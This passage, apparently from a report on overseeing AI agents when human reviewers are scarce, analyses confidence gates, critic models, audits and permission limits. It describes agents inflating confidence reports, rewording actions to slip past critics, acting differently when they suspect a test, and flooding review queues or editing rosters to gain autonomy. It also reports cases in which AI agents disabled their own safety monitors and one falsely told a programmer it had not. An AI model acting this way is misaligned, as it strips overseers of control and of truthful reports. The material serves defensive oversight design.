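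Reviewers also miss failures, which is a harder problem. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of success, and the reviewer notices only 17% of failures, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's study caught dangerous commands early in a session. She will record a success 1 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 94.9% of the time. The agent gets its best score by predicting what she records, so it should report about 95% even if it gains nothing from approval. Multiplying the scores can make up for rare checks, but not for missed failures, because they still count as successes. Reviewers with limited hours should therefore score a few actions thoroughly.

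The model also scores the agent's reports on actions that the gate refuses, so someone has to find out whether each of those actions would have worked, perhaps by trying it on a copy of the database. If the company scores only the reports on actions that ran, the agent's incentives change and the formula for the bar no longer applies.

### Letting another model make the estimate

Lovén and colleagues propose using one model, the actor, to choose an action and another, the critic, to estimate the action's chance of success. The developer trains the critic only for accuracy. Since the critic gets no reward when the action is approved, it scores best by reporting its true estimate. The overseer can therefore set the approval threshold at the break-even chance of success, rather than higher.

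This holds up much better when checks are scarce. The critic gets no reward for approval, and dividing zero by v still gives zero, so partial scoring slows its learning without giving it a reason to inflate its assessments. But it still learns the wrong lesson from failures that reviewers miss.

The proof assumes that the critic has all the information the actor has about the action. If the actor has read in an old log that a tax job uses the column, but the critic sees only the command to delete the column, the critic's estimate will be honest but wrong. The critic may also miss the same problems as the actor if both models learned from similar data.

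Small errors in a critic's estimates can let through many bad actions. Suppose 1,000 actions have chances of success spread evenly from 60% to 100%, and the critic's estimates are five points too high half the time and five points too low the other half. With the gate at 80%, the critic will wrongly approve about 62 actions, yet its accuracy loss is only 0.0025, which would count as excellent on most tests. With one-point errors, it would wrongly approve about 12, for a loss of 0.0001. Lovén and colleagues show that the share of wrong approvals generally grows in proportion to the critic's error, while the accuracy loss grows with the square of the error. An overseer should therefore test a critic on actions close to the gate, because its average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it judges them.

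The actor can also exploit the critic's errors by rewording an action and trying again. If each rewording of a 78% action gets a fresh estimate, equally likely to be five points too high or too low, the action passes half the time on one try and 97% of the time within five. Even if the critic is honest, the version it approves is one it overrated. The software should treat all versions of an action as the same action and hold it after the first refusal.

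A model's internal signals can also provide confidence estimates. Lovén and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words because its stated confidence was useless. In an archived run, the model stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence in the rest, whether or not they were right. But the word probabilities could be distorted too, and they bunched just above the gate once the software favoured answers that passed. An internal signal is trustworthy only if neither training nor selection rewards the model for getting past the gate.

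### Making estimators compete

A critic scored on the accuracy of its predictions can gain by steering the decision toward outcomes that are easy to predict, even if it has no stake in approval. *Joint Scoring Rules* removes that incentive by using two or more forecasters and giving each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. An easier outcome then raises all the accuracy scores equally, so no forecaster gains by bringing it about.

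In the earlier example, action A had a 60% chance of success and action B had 10%, and a single forecaster gained by claiming that A had only a 5% chance. Suppose instead that there are two forecasters, and the overseer believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one claims 5% for A and the other reports 60%, she takes A. The dishonest forecaster's expected score then falls 0.55², or about 0.30, below its rival's. Lying together isn't stable either, because each forecaster could gain about 0.30 by switching to the truth.

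In a toy environment, training on this competitive score also removed manipulation that the models had already learned. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a demanding assumption for a model judging an unfamiliar database. Competition also removes only the incentive to manipulate that comes from the accuracy score. If a developer rewards both forecasters whenever an action goes ahead, both can still gain by overstating its chances of success.

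### Finding inflation in the record

An auditor can look for inflation by comparing an agent's reports with how often it succeeds. If Δ is the size of the inflation, and she accepts the same small chance of a false alarm and of a miss, Lovén and colleagues show that the following number of scored outcomes is enough:

2 × ln(1 / chance of error) / Δ².

With a 5% chance of each type of error, detecting inflation of ten percentage points takes about 600 outcomes, five points takes 2,400, and one point takes 60,000. There is also a proven matching lower bound. For reports that aren't close to 0% or 100%, the number of outcomes that any comparison of this kind needs must grow with 1 / Δ², where Δ is the size of the inflation.

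A company that makes 50 checks a day would need 12 days to detect ten points of inflation, 48 days to detect five, and more than three years to detect one. With half as many reviewers, detection would take twice as long. If the agent takes 500 actions a day, it will have taken 6,000 by the time the auditor finds ten-point inflation. An audit like this can justify withdrawing permissions for the next month, but it is far too slow to prevent immediate harm. It also can't distinguish exaggeration from honest error, as the earlier comparison of inflation and miscalibration showed.

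False certainty is much easier to catch, because a single failure disproves a report of 100%. If the real chance of success is 90%, an auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 29 checks, while at 99% she needs 299 checks. Requiring agents to report near-certainty before they act at night therefore also helps auditors, although under the random-approval rule auditors should expect those reports to be false.

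Inflated reports cluster at the bar, and software can detect the cluster without knowing outcomes or having a reviewer on duty. If the bar is 90% and the agent reports exactly 90% for every action between 80% and 90%, then 1,000 actions spread evenly from 60% to 100% produce about 250 reports of exactly 90%. An honest agent would give only about 50 reports within a point of 90%. The count can show that many reports are false, but it can't identify which ones. Lovén and Tarkoma describe such a test for several agents reporting on related tasks, and it assumes that the auditor knows how honest reports would be distributed. An agent could also hide the cluster by scattering its reports slightly above the bar, with very little loss of accuracy.

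### Confidence lowered on purpose

Audits can also expose faked uncertainty. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) consider a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It could train its model to be "uncertain" about them, so that they face a long manual review and many give up. Regulators would then see fewer rejections.

An attack called Mirage shows that this is feasible. It trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers for inputs in a chosen region, while keeping the right answer slightly ahead. One test targeted images of willow trees in a model that sorted images into 20 groups. Training pushed the model towards giving the right group a probability of only about 19% and every other group about 4%. The model still classified 92% of the willows correctly, the same as before, so an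 audit of accuracy alone would not have detected the attack.

The attack does leave a large gap between confidence and accuracy, 58 percentage points at the confidence level it targeted. Confidential Guardian looks for such gaps without revealing the provider's model. It uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The provider first commits to one model so that it can't swap in another later. It then proves that this model produced the answers to the auditor's test cases, sorts the answers into groups by confidence, and proves that the gap in each group is below a tolerance the auditor set. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

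For a model that predicts people's income, the proof took 0.73 seconds per test case, so 1,000 cases would take about 12 minutes. For an image model that estimates age, each case took 333 seconds and required 1.27 gigabytes of communication, so 1,000 cases would take nearly four days. The method is far from practical for a large language model.

An audit with prepared test cases has an advantage when reviewers are scarce, because experts can work out the right answers in advance and the auditor can reuse them at any hour. But the cases have to include the people or actions that the provider has targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of those cases from the test set, the attack became much harder to detect. A failed audit also doesn't prove bad intent, since ordinary training can leave a model badly calibrated.

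### Tests that the model notices

Proof that a model is well calibrated on test cases is weak evidence of its calibration in ordinary work if it behaves differently in the two settings. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Audits are the most exposed to this problem because they often take place in artificial settings that a model can recognise. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

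A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, so that figure doesn't show that its results were misleading. In the worst case, though, an agent inflates its confidence only when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose it then inflates by ten points. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during the audit, its average inflation there is only 0.4 points. By the formula above, the auditor would need about 374,000 outcomes to detect the inflation, instead of 600.

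Scoring real work avoids most of this. Reviewers can pick past actions at random from the log, after the agent has reported its confidence and acted, so there is no separate test for it to recognise. These reviews take the same scarce hours as any others, and they come too late to prevent irreversible actions. Still, 600 outcomes from real work are better evidence than many thousands from a test the agent may have noticed. An overseer should want some outcomes from real work before widening an agent's permissions.

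### Permissions the agent can't change

None of these safeguards is fast enough to stop a bad deletion tonight if the estimate behind it is wrong. A limit in the surrounding software can stop it, because the limit doesn't use an estimate. For example, at 6 p.m. the company's login system could replace the agent's database credentials with ones that don't let it delete columns, even if it reports 100% confidence.

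Lovén and colleagues describe a related solution, in which the overseer lists in advance which actions the agent may take in which situations and hands the rest to someone competent. Their proof assumes that a verifier blocks every violation and that this person does the job as well as the best agent would. Credentials can do the blocking without any judgement, even at night, but the remaining work has to wait until morning, when a competent person is available.

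Such limits are blunt, since they delay even a deletion that is 99.9% certain to be safe. They also fail if permitted actions can lead to forbidden ones. An agent allowed only to edit files could change a script so that it deletes the column when it runs at nine o'clock with an engineer's credentials. The night-time limits have to cover those files too.

Recent events show why the monitor needs the same protection. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project and told the programmer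 it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Zorz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that these were routine coding tasks. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and couldn't say whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The difference matters for training, but an overseer can prevent a repeat without settling it. In both cases the agent could switch off or remove something meant to monitor it, and in one the agent gave a false account of what it had done.

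The monitor should therefore run under an account that the agent can't alter, and the software that grants permissions should get its information directly from the monitor. Suppose the monitor sends that software a signed message every minute. If two in a row fail to arrive, the agent drops to its night-time permissions until an engineer investigates. An agent that switches off its monitor, by accident or on purpose, then loses permissions. A network fault will sometimes have the same effect, but the protection is usually worth a few minutes of held work.

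### Protecting the signal that reviewers are available

A throttle also depends on a signal of how much checking is available, and an agent could distort that signal in the same ways. The simplest way is to edit it directly. An agent with access to the duty roster could add a name, and one with access to the approval queue could mark its own requests as answered. The roster and the queue's records need to be read-only for every agent, including those that maintain the company's internal tools.

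An agent can distort some signals without editing anything. Suppose the company restores afternoon permissions once the average wait for an answer has stayed below five minutes for an hour. Ten serious requests have each waited 15 minutes. If the agent adds 40 trivial requests and the engineer answers each in a minute, the average falls to 3.8 minutes and the permissions return, even though nobody has more time for the serious requests. The age of the oldest unanswered request is harder to manipulate, because extra requests can't reduce it. The company's own software could also send occasional test requests and time the answers.

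An agent could also flood the review queue to gain autonomy, because under the queueing rules from content moderation, the software decides more cases alone when the queue is long. A rule that approves any request after an hour of silence has the same weakness. A throttle removes this incentive by giving the agent less freedom as the queue grows. But one agent's flood would still take permissions away from all the others and tire the reviewer, whose catch rate would fall.

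Quotas limit the damage one agent can do by flooding the review queue. If an engineer can review six changes an hour for three agents, each agent could get two places an hour. When one agent sends 30 requests at once, two join the shared queue and the other 28 wait in that agent's own list. Without the quota, the next agent's request would wait five hours behind them. The availability signal should count only the requests in the shared queue. An honest agent with an unusually difficult job will sometimes run out of places, so the company could let it use places the other agents leave empty.

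Outsiders can also use up reviewers' time without controlling an agent. Rabanser and colleagues cite research by Lorenz and colleagues in which attackers corrupt a model's training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback to a person. Quotas don't stop this if every agent becomes unsure at once, because each one stays within its limit while most of the work waits. If the company sees a sudden rise in requests from all its agents, it should keep the limits in place and look for the cause before letting any of them act without review.
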